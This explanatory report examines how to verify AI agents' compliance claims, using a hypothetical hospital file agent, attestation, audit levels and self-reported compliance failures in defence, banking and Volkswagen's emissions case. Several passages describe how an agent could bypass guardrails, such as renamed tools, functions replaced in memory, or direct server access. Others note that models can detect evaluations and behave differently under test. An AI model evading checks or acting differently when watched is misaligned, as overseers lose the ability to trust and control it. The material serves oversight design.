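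The hospital should therefore give more weight to an attestation from a machine that the firm can't touch, such as one in a large cloud company's data centre. Schnabl and colleagues also suggest repeating an audit on hardware from different makers, so that readers can choose which attestation to trust. But then a flaw in any one of the machines could leak the model or the test questions.

### Proof without trusted hardware

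A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that they did a computation correctly without revealing its private inputs, and without asking the reader to trust a chip maker. For an audit of an AI model, it could work like this:

1. The company publishes a cryptographic commitment to its model. Like a hash, this fixes which model it means without revealing the model.
2. The auditor supplies the test questions, and the company runs the model on them.
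3. The company's software expresses the run as a large set of equations and produces a short proof that a model matching the commitment satisfies all of them.
4. Anyone can check the proof against the commitment, the questions and the answers.

A valid proof shows, with a negligible chance of error, that the answers came from the committed model. But making the proof takes a lot of computing. Schnabl and colleagues describe such proofs for AI models as orders of magnitude slower than their own method. The 2024 zkLLM paper reported that its system could prove a run of a model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes, which may be acceptable for a short audit but not for every step of a working agent.

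Checking a fixed rule takes far less computation than running a language model. The folder-tidying firm might therefore be able to prove that every action in its log obeyed the deletion rule, without showing the hospital any other customer's file names. But if the log omitted 50 of 1,000 actions, the proof would still be valid for the other 950.

### What a valid proof leaves open

Attestation can show which policy the software loaded, but not whether it was the right one. For example, a deletion rule that permits overwriting would pass every cryptographic check described here. Microsoft's *Agent Governance Toolkit Threat Model* lists valid but overly permissive policies as a remaining risk. It also warns that an agent can get past a rule that refers to a tool by name if someone registers the tool under another name.

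Defenders can reply that a proof at least shows which policy applied. If the firm publishes the policy, an expert can review it once, and the findings hold wherever an attestation shows the same policy. Jin and colleagues propose that researchers use shared benchmarks and deliberate attacks to establish which open-source guardrails are good enough, and that users ask for proof that those guardrails are in use.

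The firm might also have one system audited and sell another. The reply-by-reply attestations of Schnabl and colleagues address this well if the customer's software checks them. But their method also allows a company to have a compressed model audited and then sell the full one, with an attestation that the compressed model was made from the full one. In their tests, the compressed model in the enclave scored lower on general knowledge than the full model, although the set-ups also differed in other ways. The audit result is therefore only an approximation for the model that customers use. For an agent, confirming that the models match isn't enough, because the firm could change the agent's instructions or tools after the audit.

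The toolkit logs attempted actions, so even a protected log doesn't show what happened on the hospital's file server. Microsoft is working on checks that would run after each action and record whether it succeeded, failed or had an unknown result. If the firm writes and runs those checks, the hospital still depends on the firm for what goes into the log, so the hospital's own server log would be better evidence.

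The last difficulty is where the checking software runs. The toolkit can run in the same process as the agent, so they share memory, and an agent that can execute code there might alter the policy check or the logger. The integrity check hashes compiled functions because someone can replace a function in memory without changing its file. But the command-line version of the check starts a separate process with its own copy of the code, so it can't detect a replacement made inside the agent's process. A check inside the agent's process could, but whoever replaced the function could also disable the check.

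Microsoft recommends the single-process arrangement for development and testing. For live systems, it suggests collecting the log in a separate container or on a central server. *Microsoft Agent Governance Toolkit*, an independent guide, notes that the toolkit enforces its rules in Python code rather than in the operating system, and that its documentation recommends running agents in separate containers.

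An enclave doesn't solve this problem if the agent and the guardrail share it. In Jin and colleagues' system, the measurement covers the guardrail but not the developer's agent. If the agent could run commands inside the enclave, it might bypass the guardrail while the attestation remained valid. The researchers suggest letting the developer supply only text instructions, not executable code. An agent that has to run its own code would need to do so outside the enclave, with the guardrail controlling its only route to the hospital's files.

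## The case for independent verification, and what it should include

A signature can show that nobody has altered a log, but someone still has to judge whether the deletion rule should have covered overwriting. Supporters of independent verification argue that the judge shouldn't be anyone who built the rule, chose the risk category it counts towards, or gains from a good grade. Microsoft wrote the Agent Governance Toolkit's controls, the mapping and the program that checks them, and the folder-tidying firm can change the list of controls. Microsoft benefits if its toolkit looks complete, and the firm benefits if the hospital buys.

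Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* calls for the builder, the tester and the standard-setter to be three separate entities. Fathom is an American nonprofit that has spent two years developing such a model.

The case for independent verification holds even if everyone is honest, because an engineer who didn't think of overwriting when writing the rule probably won't think of it when writing the test. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) also describes pressure on safety teams inside AI companies to narrow a review or sign off early so that a product can launch on time.

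The international ethics code for accountants names five threats to an examiner's independence. For the folder-tidying firm, they might look like this:

- Self-review: the examiner helped to write the deletion rule.
- Self-interest: the examiner owns shares in the firm or depends on its fees.
- Advocacy: the examiner has promoted the agent to hospitals.
- Familiarity: the examiner has known the engineers for years and takes their word for things.
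- Intimidation: the firm hints that it will hire someone else after a bad report.

An outside company can face any of these threats, so hiring one does not guarantee independence. The code also requires accountants to appear independent to a reasonable outsider. Appearance matters because the hospital can't know what the examiner was thinking.

### What an accountant does before signing

An accountant can give reasonable or limited assurance. Reasonable assurance means high confidence, but not a guarantee. The accountant gathers enough evidence to give a positive opinion, for example that the deletion rule operated effectively from January to December. For limited assurance, the accountant does less work and reports only that nothing came to light to suggest that the rule had failed. A SOC 2 report gives reasonable assurance.

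ISAE 3000, the international standard for assurance on matters other than past financial statements, requires broadly the same steps for both:

1. The accountants confirm that they are independent and competent to do the work.
2. They check that the criteria suit the claim. Criteria have to be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable.
3. They learn how the system works and decide how large an error would affect a reader's decision.
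4. They look for ways in which the claim could be wrong and gather evidence. For reasonable assurance, they assess the risk of error across the whole claim and test any controls they rely on. For limited assurance, they concentrate on the likeliest errors and rely mostly on questions and comparisons, but they have to investigate further if something looks wrong.
5. They ask managers to confirm in writing that they have disclosed everything relevant. This doesn't replace other evidence.
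6. They weigh the evidence, including anything that contradicts the claim. They then sign a clean conclusion, a conclusion with exceptions, an adverse conclusion, or a statement that they can't reach one.

If the firm claims that its agent can't destroy patient records, the accountants would find that the criterion behind its Grade A, the presence of ten components, is neither relevant nor complete. They would have to turn the job down or get the firm to narrow its claim, perhaps to "these ten components were installed on this machine on 3 June", which would be of little use to the hospital.

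### Audits of frontier AI companies

Brundage and colleagues adapt the idea of assurance levels to companies that develop frontier AI, meaning general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the state of the art. Auditors would verify a company's safety and security claims and judge its practices against its own policies, the law and industry best practice. They propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

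| Level | Time | Access | What auditors can find | What they can miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Queries to the system, some internal documents | Glaring gaps between policies and documents | Gaps between documents and practice | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Months | Partial access to the system's internals, sample logs, staff interviews | Negligence, cherry-picked test results | Problems outside the sample, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
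| AAL-3 | Years | All models, records and staff | Most concealment | Tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Hardware checks, unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

In January 2026 the researchers considered AAL-1 achievable, expected AAL-2 to be achievable by mid-year, and thought AAL-3 and AAL-4 were not yet feasible. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. AAL-1 is labeled "limited assurance", but the researchers acknowledge that some other professions wouldn't call this amount of work an audit.

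The researchers want auditors to look at the whole company because an accurate finding about one part can mislead readers about the rest. They describe four ways this happens, and all four could affect the folder-tidying firm. The auditor might test the hospital version while other customers use a version with wider permissions. The firm might change a setting after the test. A tool for moving files and a tool for emptying the archive might each be safe alone but destroy records when the agent uses one after the other. The customer login might be secure while the engineers' access is not.

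The paper has 48 authors, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and staff of METR and Apollo Research, two organisations that evaluate AI models. The authors don't necessarily agree with every claim, and some of their employers would probably get more work if companies adopted the proposal. According to Brundage and colleagues, OpenAI and Anthropic had established relationships with outside evaluators by late 2025, while Meta, Mistral and xAI engaged with them less consistently.

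### Reviews of a company's own safety rules

By May 2025, twelve AI companies had published a safety framework, which is their own set of rules for keeping severe risks acceptable. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) proposes that outsiders check whether companies follow these rules. Two of the twelve, Anthropic and G42, had committed to commissioning such reviews by that date.

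The paper separates compliance reviews, which check whether a company does what it promised, from adequacy reviews, which check whether the promise is good enough. If the folder-tidying firm promised only to block the delete command, it could pass a compliance review even if its agent overwrote records every day.

The company or a contractor makes a vague commitment testable by turning it into controls. In one example, the objective is to keep a safety case (a structured argument that a model is safe) accurate after the model's release. The five controls for this objective include two named monitors and a quarterly review of threats, and the reviewer marks each control as implemented or not. This is uncomfortably close to a coverage score, particularly if the company designed the controls. However, the reviewer also tests a random selection of the controls, so the result depends on how demanding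 those tests are.

Homewood and colleagues group the possible evidence into four tiers. For the deletion rule, these might be an organisation chart showing who is responsible for it, the written procedure for changing it, interviews with the engineers who change it, and the system's logs. They also offer a "minimalist" form of review, in which a large accounting firm reads only high-level evidence, such as the chart and board minutes, and the company announces that a review took place. This review would be independent, but outsiders would learn very little from it about how the system behaves.

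### How much access an examiner needs

An examiner with black-box access can only send inputs to a system and look at the outputs. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue that examiners also need white-box access to the model's inner workings, which allows stronger attacks and closer study of why a model fails. They also call for "outside-the-box" access to information about how the company built and deployed the system, such as its code, data and internal test results.

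*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the necessary minimum because it gives concrete evidence about the actual system, works regardless of the system's internals, and carries less risk for the company than deeper access. The two papers are compatible, because black-box access can be necessary without being sufficient. Examiners have to run the agent to find out what it does, but they also need documents to see its earlier settings.

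For a product like the folder-tidying agent, the most useful inside access is probably to its policy files, permissions and change history, rather than to the language model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour). The firm may not have the weights anyway if it rents the model from another company. Kaptein and colleagues point out that nobody can audit guardrails separately from the agent if they are built into its code. An examiner's work is easier when the controls run outside the agent.

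### Licensed verifiers

In another group of proposals, the government sets the safety outcomes and licenses private independent verification organisations (IVOs) to check whether AI companies meet them. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield developed the underlying idea of competing private regulators under government supervision. The policy writer Dean Ball proposed a voluntary version, summarised in *Liability for misuse of models*, in which developers that meet a licensed body's standards would gain protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models.

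The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July, would make verification compulsory for the biggest developers. It has two tiers, which correspond closely to the split between compliance and adequacy:

| | Large developers | Very large developers |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue over three years | Over $50 million | Over $5 billion |
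| Spending on AI development over three years | At least $1 billion | At least $10 billion |
| What the outsider examines | Whether the developer follows its own framework | Also whether the framework and practices are adequate |
| Who examines it | An independent auditor | Also a licensed IVO |
| How often | Yearly | IVO reports at least every six months |

The compliance auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer may not tie payment to the result. The IVO must send its report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer cannot edit it first. It must also disclose any limits on its access. The IVO has a strong reason to report problems, because it loses its licence if a model it verified turns out to be too risky. The exception is when the IVO had reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix, and the developer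 failed to act.

Fathom supports the FRONTIER Act because it licenses competing verifiers without fixing one testing method in law. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, gives more qualified support in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026). LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the bill as pending in a House committee. California has already passed a voluntary scheme for independent verification organizations, and Connecticut has passed a pilot.

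AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* opposes the usual IVO design because developers would typically choose and pay their verifiers. A verifier known to be strict could lose customers to a lenient one. The essay proposes mandatory liability insurance, since an insurer that misjudges a risk loses its own money.

Insurance could fix the incentive by having the insurer choose the verifier, but the verifier would still need to find out what the developer does. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* explains that insurers can't see whether the controls their customers claim to have actually exist, and that the cyber insurance market took about 20 years to mature and never developed a way to verify them.

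### Nine requirements

These proposals, together with the weaknesses of the toolkit's grade, suggest nine requirements for an independent check of an AI agent:

1. The verifier sets the scope and the denominator. It chooses which agents, versions and risks to examine, so the firm can't raise its score by shortening the list. The firm may argue that a risk doesn't apply, and the report includes its reasons.
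2. The verifier checks every mapping against the framework's own text. It would reject a logging component as evidence under the number that OWASP gives to memory poisoning.
3. The verifier reruns the firm's tests. It asks for the record of every run, including those that failed, and investigates any result it can't reproduce.
4. The verifier tries violations of its own on the configuration that customers use. The firm doesn't see them beforehand. Brundage and colleagues also want companies to promise not to train their systems on an auditor's questions without consent.
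5. The verifier has enough access to answer the question. If the firm refuses access without a good reason, the verifier may assume the worst about whatever it couldn't examine.
6. The firm is not the only party that chooses and pays the verifier. Buyers, an insurer or a fund run by a regulator could do so. In other fields, auditors often treat a client that supplies more than 10% or 15% of their yearly fees as a threat to their independence.
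7. Someone re-checks the verifier. Suppose a careless verifier does 20 audits a year, and a second team repeats each one with a probability of 10% and notices the carelessness half the time. The chance of catching that verifier within a year is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%.
8. The verifier publishes the scope, the level of assurance, the exceptions and an expiry date. Readers also need to know which changes to the system would end the report's validity sooner.
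9. The verifier is liable for false statements, and a named person signs the report. The firm is liable for false information that it gave the verifier.

Auditors' liability should be limited. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors usually have far less money than the companies they examine, so they may refuse to audit the riskiest systems if one honest mistake could ruin them. They suggest protecting auditors who act in good faith and follow established practice, but oppose giving developers a broad liability shield in return for a shallow audit.

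### Re-examining the agent graded "A, 100%"

Suppose the hospital and the firm's other customers jointly hire a verifier. Before testing anything, the verifier counts the controls again. Four of OWASP's ten risks have no obvious counterpart among the toolkit's checks. Unless the firm can point to other controls for them, its coverage is at most 60%, which is a D on Microsoft's scale, three letters below the original grade.

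The verifier then asks for the following:

| Question | Documents and access | Test | Result that would overturn the grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did the tool grade? | The full compliance record, a list of agents and versions on sale | Match the record to the hospital's version | The record describes another version or an empty build machine |
| Does the rule protect records? | Live policy files, the agent's tools and file permissions | Try every command that could destroy a file, including overwriting | A test file disappears or loses its contents |
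| Did the rule work all year? | History of policy changes, the agent's log, the hospital's server log | Compare the two logs | The rule was off from March to May, or a deletion is missing from the agent's log |
| Can the agent get around the rule? | An exact copy of the live system, its network routes and passwords | Have the agent run code that contacts the file server directly | A file changes and the agent's log has no entry |
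| Can permitted steps add up to harm? | The rules for every agent that shares data | Have one agent read an invented patient's record and another send an email | The record reaches an outside address |

The verifier runs the destructive tests on the copy, using invented patients. It confirms that the copy has the same policy files, permissions and software as the live system, then repeats a few tests on the live system with worthless files. The number of trials depends on how rare a failure the verifier needs to rule out.

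Some results should count more than others. If the firm can't find a meeting's minutes, the verifier can list that as an exception. But if the agent destroys even one test record, the claim that it can't destroy records is false, however many other controls passed. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* recommends similar treatment for leaks of personal data in regulated settings, where a single proven leak may justify a worse grade whatever the average. Its method also leaves a visible blank wherever nobody has tested a known cause of a risk.

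In the final report, the verifier might state that version 4.2 of the agent did not delete or overwrite a protected file in any of 3,000 trials. It might list as an exception the period from 3 March to 9 May, when the rule was off, and state that it did not test memory poisoning. The report might expire after six months, or earlier if the firm changed the model, the policy files or the agent's tools. It would be less impressive than "A, 100%", but the hospital could use it to decide which folders to open to the agent.

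### Cost, secrecy and the shortage of examiners

Even the lightest audit could ruin a small firm at the prices Brundage and colleagues estimate for frontier companies. An audit of one product with a few permissions should cost much less, but some costs are no lower for small firms. Homewood and colleagues acknowledge that reviews may be too expensive for small AI companies.

Hospitals that use the same agent could save time by sharing one verification. If 40 hospitals each spend five days testing the agent, they use 200 working days. If one verifier spends 30 days and each hospital spends half a day reading the report, the total is 50. Further up the supply chain, one examination of Microsoft's toolkit could serve every firm that uses it, so each firm's verifier would need to check only how that firm has set it up. Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit of a company that builds on a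 frontier model is fully credible only if someone has audited the model too.

Firms also worry, with some reason, that verifiers could expose their secrets. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents involving third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020, although third parties include far more than auditors. A firm can have verifiers work on its premises, log which files they open, and forbid copying. It can also publish a shortened report if the verifier confirms that it is a fair summary. METR did something similar for Anthropic when it read the full version of a report on sabotage risks and commented publicly on whether the company's redactions were reasonable. Secrecy may justify leaving out a password or a method of attack, but not the fact that the verifier could not test something.

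The shortage of examiners is harder to solve quickly. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that specialised organisations had only a few hundred full-time staff working on frontier AI safety evaluations. Homewood and colleagues found that the large accounting firms are experienced in compliance reviews but know little about frontier AI, while evaluation organisations such as METR know frontier AI but have little experience with compliance reviews. The paper suggests combining the two kinds of organisation. If a law required thousands of audits next year, many would probably be superficial.

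The shortage should be less severe for ordinary agents. Testing whether a folder-tidying agent can get around a file permission takes much the same skills as penetration testing, a well-established profession in which companies hire security specialists to break into their systems. Judging whether a new frontier model could help make a biological weapon takes much rarer expertise.

### Unsettled standards and changing models

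Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there are no generally accepted, detailed criteria yet for auditing frontier AI. If the criteria are too loose, companies can look for a lenient auditor, and if they are too rigid, auditors end up following a checklist mechanically. Human assessors also disagree about ordinary compliance evidence, as the two in Bhaladhare's experiment often did.

The lack of a mature standard is a good reason not to give an agent a single official grade now, but a weaker reason not to verify specific claims. A verifier can test whether an agent can overwrite a file in a protected folder without such a standard. For broader judgements, a second verifier could assess the same evidence, and how often the two agree would show readers how much the result depends on who did the assessment.

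Frequent updates are a reason to doubt an old report. Brundage and colleagues say an audit finding about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks, and they want certificates to lose their validity automatically when an important assumption no longer holds. It is hard to decide which changes are important enough to require a new audit. If minor changes counted, such as corrections to the wording of a menu, certificates would quickly become invalid.

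For the folder-tidying agent, the response could depend on what the firm changed. A new menu would need only an entry in the change history. A new language model would mean suspending the certificate until the agent passed the verifier's tests again, which software could run overnight. A new tool that could send email would require the verifier to reconsider the scope, because the old tests didn't cover whether the agent could leak a file.

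### Matching the check to the risk

Few agents need all nine requirements in full. The level of checking could depend on how much damage the agent could do and whether anyone could undo it:

| What the agent can do | Suitable check |
|---|---|
| Sort non-sensitive files that have backups | Self-assessment with published test results |
| Change a business's working files | Testing by the customer with worthless files |
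| Read or change patient records | Yearly independent verification, with new tests after important changes |
| Take actions that are hard to reverse, such as large payments | Independent verification with reasonable assurance for the whole period, and continuous monitoring |

The FRONTIER Act sets its tiers by revenue and spending, which are easier to measure than potential damage and may work well enough for developers of the largest models. They would work badly for agents, since a firm with five employees could sell an agent with access to a million patient records.

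Automated evidence can make the stricter checks practical. Brundage and colleagues suggest reviewing slow-changing matters such as governance once or twice a year, reviewing major events such as releases when they happen, and using automatic monitoring for settings that change daily. The toolkit already produces much of the raw evidence about an agent, including the manifest of loaded policies, the signed receipts and the log of attempted actions.

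The verifier would have to control how it collects that material. For the manifest, it could send the firm's live system a new random number at unpredictable times. The system would have to return a manifest containing that number, signed by secure hardware, within a few seconds. The firm couldn't submit an old manifest, because it wouldn't contain the new number. The firm could still run a well-configured copy just to answer these requests, so the verifier would also compare the manifest with the hospital's own record of which system had been opening its files.

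## Do organisations overstate their own compliance scores?

Independent verification is worth its cost only if organisations' own reports are often wrong. Grades for AI agents are too new to have much track record. But defence contractors, banks and carmakers have reported on their own compliance for years, and in some cases someone later checked their reports.

### How a defence contractor scores itself

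The US Defense Department buys from about 200,000 companies. Those that hold its sensitive but unclassified information have to meet the 110 security requirements in NIST Special Publication 800-171. They score their own compliance and enter the result in a government database, the Supplier Performance Risk System.

A company starts with 110 points and subtracts 5, 3 or 1 for each requirement it hasn't met, depending on how much damage the gap could do.

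| Points lost per unmet requirement | Number of requirements | Most a company can lose |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 44 | 220 |
| 3 | 14 | 42 |
| 1 | 51 | 51 |
| Total | 109 | 313 |

The lowest possible score is therefore 110 − 313 = −203. The remaining requirement, a written security plan, has no point value because without a plan there is nothing to assess.

The method gives no credit for partly meeting a requirement, with minor exceptions, according to slides by DIBCAC (2020), the department's team of cybersecurity assessors. In one exception, a company loses 3 points instead of 5 if it asks administrators and remote users, but not everyone else, for a second proof of identity.

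The weights make this a better measure than a plain coverage score. A company that fails eleven of the 5-point requirements scores 55, whereas Microsoft's formula would give it 90%, an A. But the company still decides whether it has met each requirement, which is why the department has low confidence in these self-scores, according to the consultancy ITG. DIBCAC can do a medium-confidence assessment by reviewing documents and discussing them with the company, or a high-confidence one by also observing the controls in operation.

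### Three disputed scores

LOGZONE, an Alabama logistics company that had two Navy contracts, reported a "perfect self-assessment score of 110" in October 2021, according to the settlement agreement quoted in Sidley's *DOJ Reaches $507,144 Settlement with Defense Contractor* (2026). DIBCAC assessed the company in February 2024 and gave it −170. To lose 280 points, a company has to fail at least 76 of the 109 scored requirements.

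LOGZONE agreed in June 2026 to pay $507,144. The Department of Justice's *Alabama Defense Contractor Agrees to Pay $507,144* says that the claims are only allegations and that nobody has determined liability. LOGZONE's two compliance scores are dated 28 months apart, although Arnold & Porter's *Not So Perfect* (2026) puts the gap at less than four months. A company's security could get much worse in 28 months, but the government alleges that LOGZONE had been missing required controls since May 2021, before it reported the score of 110.

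The evidence against MORSECORP (MORSE) is firmer because the company admitted the main facts. According to the Department of Justice's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million*, MORSE reported a score of 104 in January 2021, but a consultant told it in July 2022 that the true figure was −142. Alston & Bird's *DOJ Settles False Claims Act Case with MORSECORP over Cybersecurity Program* adds that MORSE had implemented only 22% of the controls at that point. MORSE left the 104 in the government's database until June 2023, three months after it received a subpoena. It could have misread the technical standard in good faith when it first reported the score, but that doesn't explain why it left the score uncorrected for eleven months after the consultant gave it the true figure.

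The third dispute was about which system the score described. In December 2020 the Georgia Institute of Technology and its research corporation reported a score of 98 for the whole campus. The government alleged that the campus had no single computer system, and that the score was for a "fictitious" or "virtual" environment that handled none of the defence information in question. It also alleged that one lab doing sensitive research for the Department of Defense ran no antivirus software until December 2021. The research corporation paid $875,000 in 2025. The Department of Justice's *Georgia Tech Research Corporation Agrees to Pay $875,000* says these claims, too, are only allegations.

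### How common the problem is

The government pursues companies it already suspects, so three settlements can't show how often contractors overstate their scores. Holland & Knight's *Department of Defense Issues Report Critical of Contractor Cybersecurity Compliance* (2023) describes five investigations of contractors who had certified their own compliance. All five found the certifications inaccurate, but this is weak evidence about contractors who weren't investigated.

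In 2019 the DoD Office of Inspector General, the department's internal watchdog, reported on an audit for which it had selected 26 contractors, though not at random. The Government Accountability Office's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2021) says the audit found that contractors did not consistently meet the requirements and that the department's contracting offices weren't checking whether they did.

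DIBCAC's figures cover more companies. In about 2022, its director, John Ellis, told README that three-quarters of 220 assessed contractors had failed to implement baseline controls (*Thousands of Pentagon contractors could buckle under cybersecurity push*). In a slightly later count from Ellis, about 25% of 300 companies met all 110 requirements (Federal News Network, *CMMC early adopter program to further spur vendor cyber actions*). Ellis said the database suggested the opposite, with a lot of "very, very, very high" scores.

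A company that falls short may still have reported its score accurately, for example as 60. Measuring overstatement would require comparing each company's own score with DIBCAC's score for the same system at about the same time, and Ellis didn't give such a comparison. DIBCAC also chose which companies to assess, so its 300 may not be typical.

Still, the 25% figure suggests that a perfect score might be weak evidence of compliance. Suppose 25 of every 100 contractors meet all the requirements and report the perfect score of 110. If a third of the other 75 also report 110, half of the perfect scores are false.

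Contractors have become less sure of their scores. Infosecurity Magazine's *US Defense Contractors Admit Their Rising CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate* (2026) describes a May 2026 survey of 302 contractors for CyberSheath, which sells compliance services. The average score rose from +33 to +51 in a year, but the share of respondents who were extremely or very confident that their score was accurate fell to 65%, from 89% in 2025 and 94% in 2024. In contrast, 96% of respondents in *State of CMMC 2.0 Preparedness in the DIB*, from the rival vendor Kiteworks, were confident that their score would survive a review. Both companies gain if contractors worry about compliance, and neither checked the scores.

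An average of +51 also means that many contractors admit to large gaps, at least to a survey firm. The +33 in 2025 was the CyberSheath report's first positive average, so earlier averages were at or below zero while Ellis was seeing so many very high scores in the government's database. Contractors may have reported higher scores to the government than to the survey firm. The two groups of companies may also have been different.

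### The outside check that the department suspended

The department planned to replace some self-scores with outside assessments. Under its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), companies with less sensitive information assess themselves, and DIBCAC assesses those with the most sensitive information. Companies in between, which hold defence-related information, would need an assessment by an accredited private firm every three years. According to GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), the programme was to start in phases from November 2025. The first phase relied mostly on self-assessment, and the second would have brought in the private assessors on 10 November 2026.

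On 13 July 2026 the Department of War suspended the second phase of CMMC. In its announcement, *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026), the department blamed "prohibitive compliance costs" that it said were driving innovative companies out of defence work. The suspension memo, as quoted in SmallGovCon's *Department of War Suspends Introduction of Phase Two of CMMC* (2026), also cites severe shortages of assessors. GAO had warned in March that the department had not documented how it would deal with such a shortage.

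These are reasons to doubt that outside assessment was affordable, but they don't show that the self-scores were accurate. The cost argument has some support, since the department's own 2021 estimates ran as high as $117,768 for one assessment. But 77% of the contractors in CyberSheath's survey said their compliance budgets were about right or more than enough. The survey would not have included companies that had already left defence work.

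For now, the department relies on self-assessments and a limited number of government checks. Senior company officials must also affirm compliance every year, which Holland & Knight (2026) calls the government's primary enforcement mechanism. The department can still demand an outside assessment for a particular contract.

SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026) reported that the department had received over 1,100 responses to its review by September, and that more than half supported the pause. The Cyber AB, which has an interest in the outcome because it accredits the assessors, replied that the department had already tried self-attestation and that it had failed. In late October, Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported that the reform task force had outlined several short- and medium-term steps.

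### Banks that graded their own risk

The evidence from banking is better because researchers could compare banks' reports with what happened later, or with other banks' reports on the same borrower. Regulators require banks to hold capital (owners' money that absorbs losses) in proportion to their risks. Large banks may estimate many of those risks with their own regulator-approved models. A lower estimate lets a bank hold less capital, so banks have a reason to underestimate their risks.

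*The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) studied 18 large banks from 2002 to 2012. Each bank reported a daily loss that it expected to exceed on only 1% of trading days. A quarter has about 63 trading days, so losses should exceed an accurate figure about 0.6 times a quarter. When a bank's capital ratio fell by one standard deviation, its losses exceeded its reported figure about 1.3 more times in the next quarter. The banks understated their risk most when they had the least capital to absorb losses and regulators most needed accurate figures.

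Markets can become more volatile just as banks lose capital, and this might explain some of the result. Plosser and Santos (2018) avoid much of that problem in *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models*. They looked at large US loans that several banks had made jointly, so each bank had estimated the same borrower's chance of default. Banks with less capital gave lower estimates. Across a portfolio, the difference was as large as one percentage point, enough to improve a bank's main capital ratio by up to 33%.

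*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2022) studies the introduction of model-based rules in Germany. Banks moved their loans to the new rules in stages, so the researchers could compare loans under the banks' own models with loans under the older fixed rules, often at the same bank. In a 2016 version of the paper, they found that the models understated default rates by 0.5 to 1 percentage points. Banks also charged higher interest on the loans under their own models, which suggests that they knew about the extra risk when they set the rates.

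The banks' models had passed a regulator's review, and software did the calculations, but the banks still influenced the estimates that went into them.

### Small companies without an auditor's check

Many smaller listed companies are exempt from the auditor's attestation, but their management must still report. This allows a rough comparison between self-reports with and without an outside check.

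Ge, Koester and McVay (2017) studied the exempt companies in *Benefits and Costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) Exemption*. The researchers couldn't see which companies had hidden a weakness, so they used a model to predict it from the companies' other characteristics. They estimated that the exemption saved $388 million in audit fees from 2007 to 2014, but that later earnings were $719 million lower because some companies reported ineffective controls as effective and didn't fix them. These companies' share prices were also slow to reflect the problem, which delayed an estimated fall of $935 million in market value. All of these figures depend on how well the model identified the companies that misreported.

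Kinney and Shepardson (2011) reached a more favourable view of self-reporting in *Do Control Effectiveness Disclosures Require SOX 404(b) Internal Control Audits?* When small companies first had to publish a management report, many more of them disclosed serious weaknesses, even though no auditor attested to the report. They concluded that these reports, combined with an ordinary audit of the accounts, might be a cheaper alternative to internal control audits for small companies. An honest manager may find problems because the law requires someone to look, and the auditor who examines the accounts may notice others.

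### A car that recognised the test

Volkswagen's diesel cars passed official emissions tests for years because their software detected when a test was under way. It used signals such as speed, air pressure, how long the engine had been running, and the position of the steering wheel, which hardly moves when a car is on rollers in a laboratory. The software ran the emissions controls fully only during tests. On the road, the cars could emit up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency, which made the case public in September 2015.

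About 11 million cars worldwide had the software. Volkswagen pleaded guilty in the United States in 2017 and agreed to pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties, on top of much larger sums for buying back cars and compensating owners.

An independent laboratory running the standard test would have got the same clean result as the company. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by putting measuring equipment in three diesel cars and driving them on ordinary roads. The two Volkswagens emitted 5 to 35 times the limit.

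A firm could rig the folder-tidying agent in the same way by loading strict rules whenever a folder's name contains "test". A language model might also behave differently under test without anyone planning it. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) asked models to tell test transcripts from real ones. The best model scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and later models may well do better. The hospital's closest equivalent to a road test is its own server log from normal work, when nothing distinguishes a test file from a patient's record.

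### What automatic scoring would have changed

If a program had calculated the defence scores, nobody at LOGZONE could have simply entered 110. Automation would have made less difference to the other cases.

| Case | How the report went wrong, or allegedly did | Likely effect of automatic scoring |
|---|---|---|
| LOGZONE | The company claimed controls that it didn't have | A scan would have found many of the technical gaps |
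| MORSE | The company kept an old score on file after learning that it was wrong | Automatic filing would have replaced the score at once |
| Georgia Tech | The score described an environment that wasn't the real one | None, if the program scanned that same environment |
| Banks | Estimates in approved models were too low | None, because software already did the calculation |
| Volkswagen | The car behaved differently during the test | None, if the program ran the standard test |

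MORSE's case is the best argument for automation, because the company had paid for an accurate assessment and didn't pass on the result. A monitor that sent its results directly to the government would have prevented this, provided the company couldn't disconnect it.

The Georgia Tech allegation is closer to the risk with Microsoft's toolkit, which can grade a build machine that no customer uses. Automation stops an engineer from ticking a box for a missing component, but the firm can raise the score just as much through its choice of machine, controls and manifest, and that choice is harder to see in the result.

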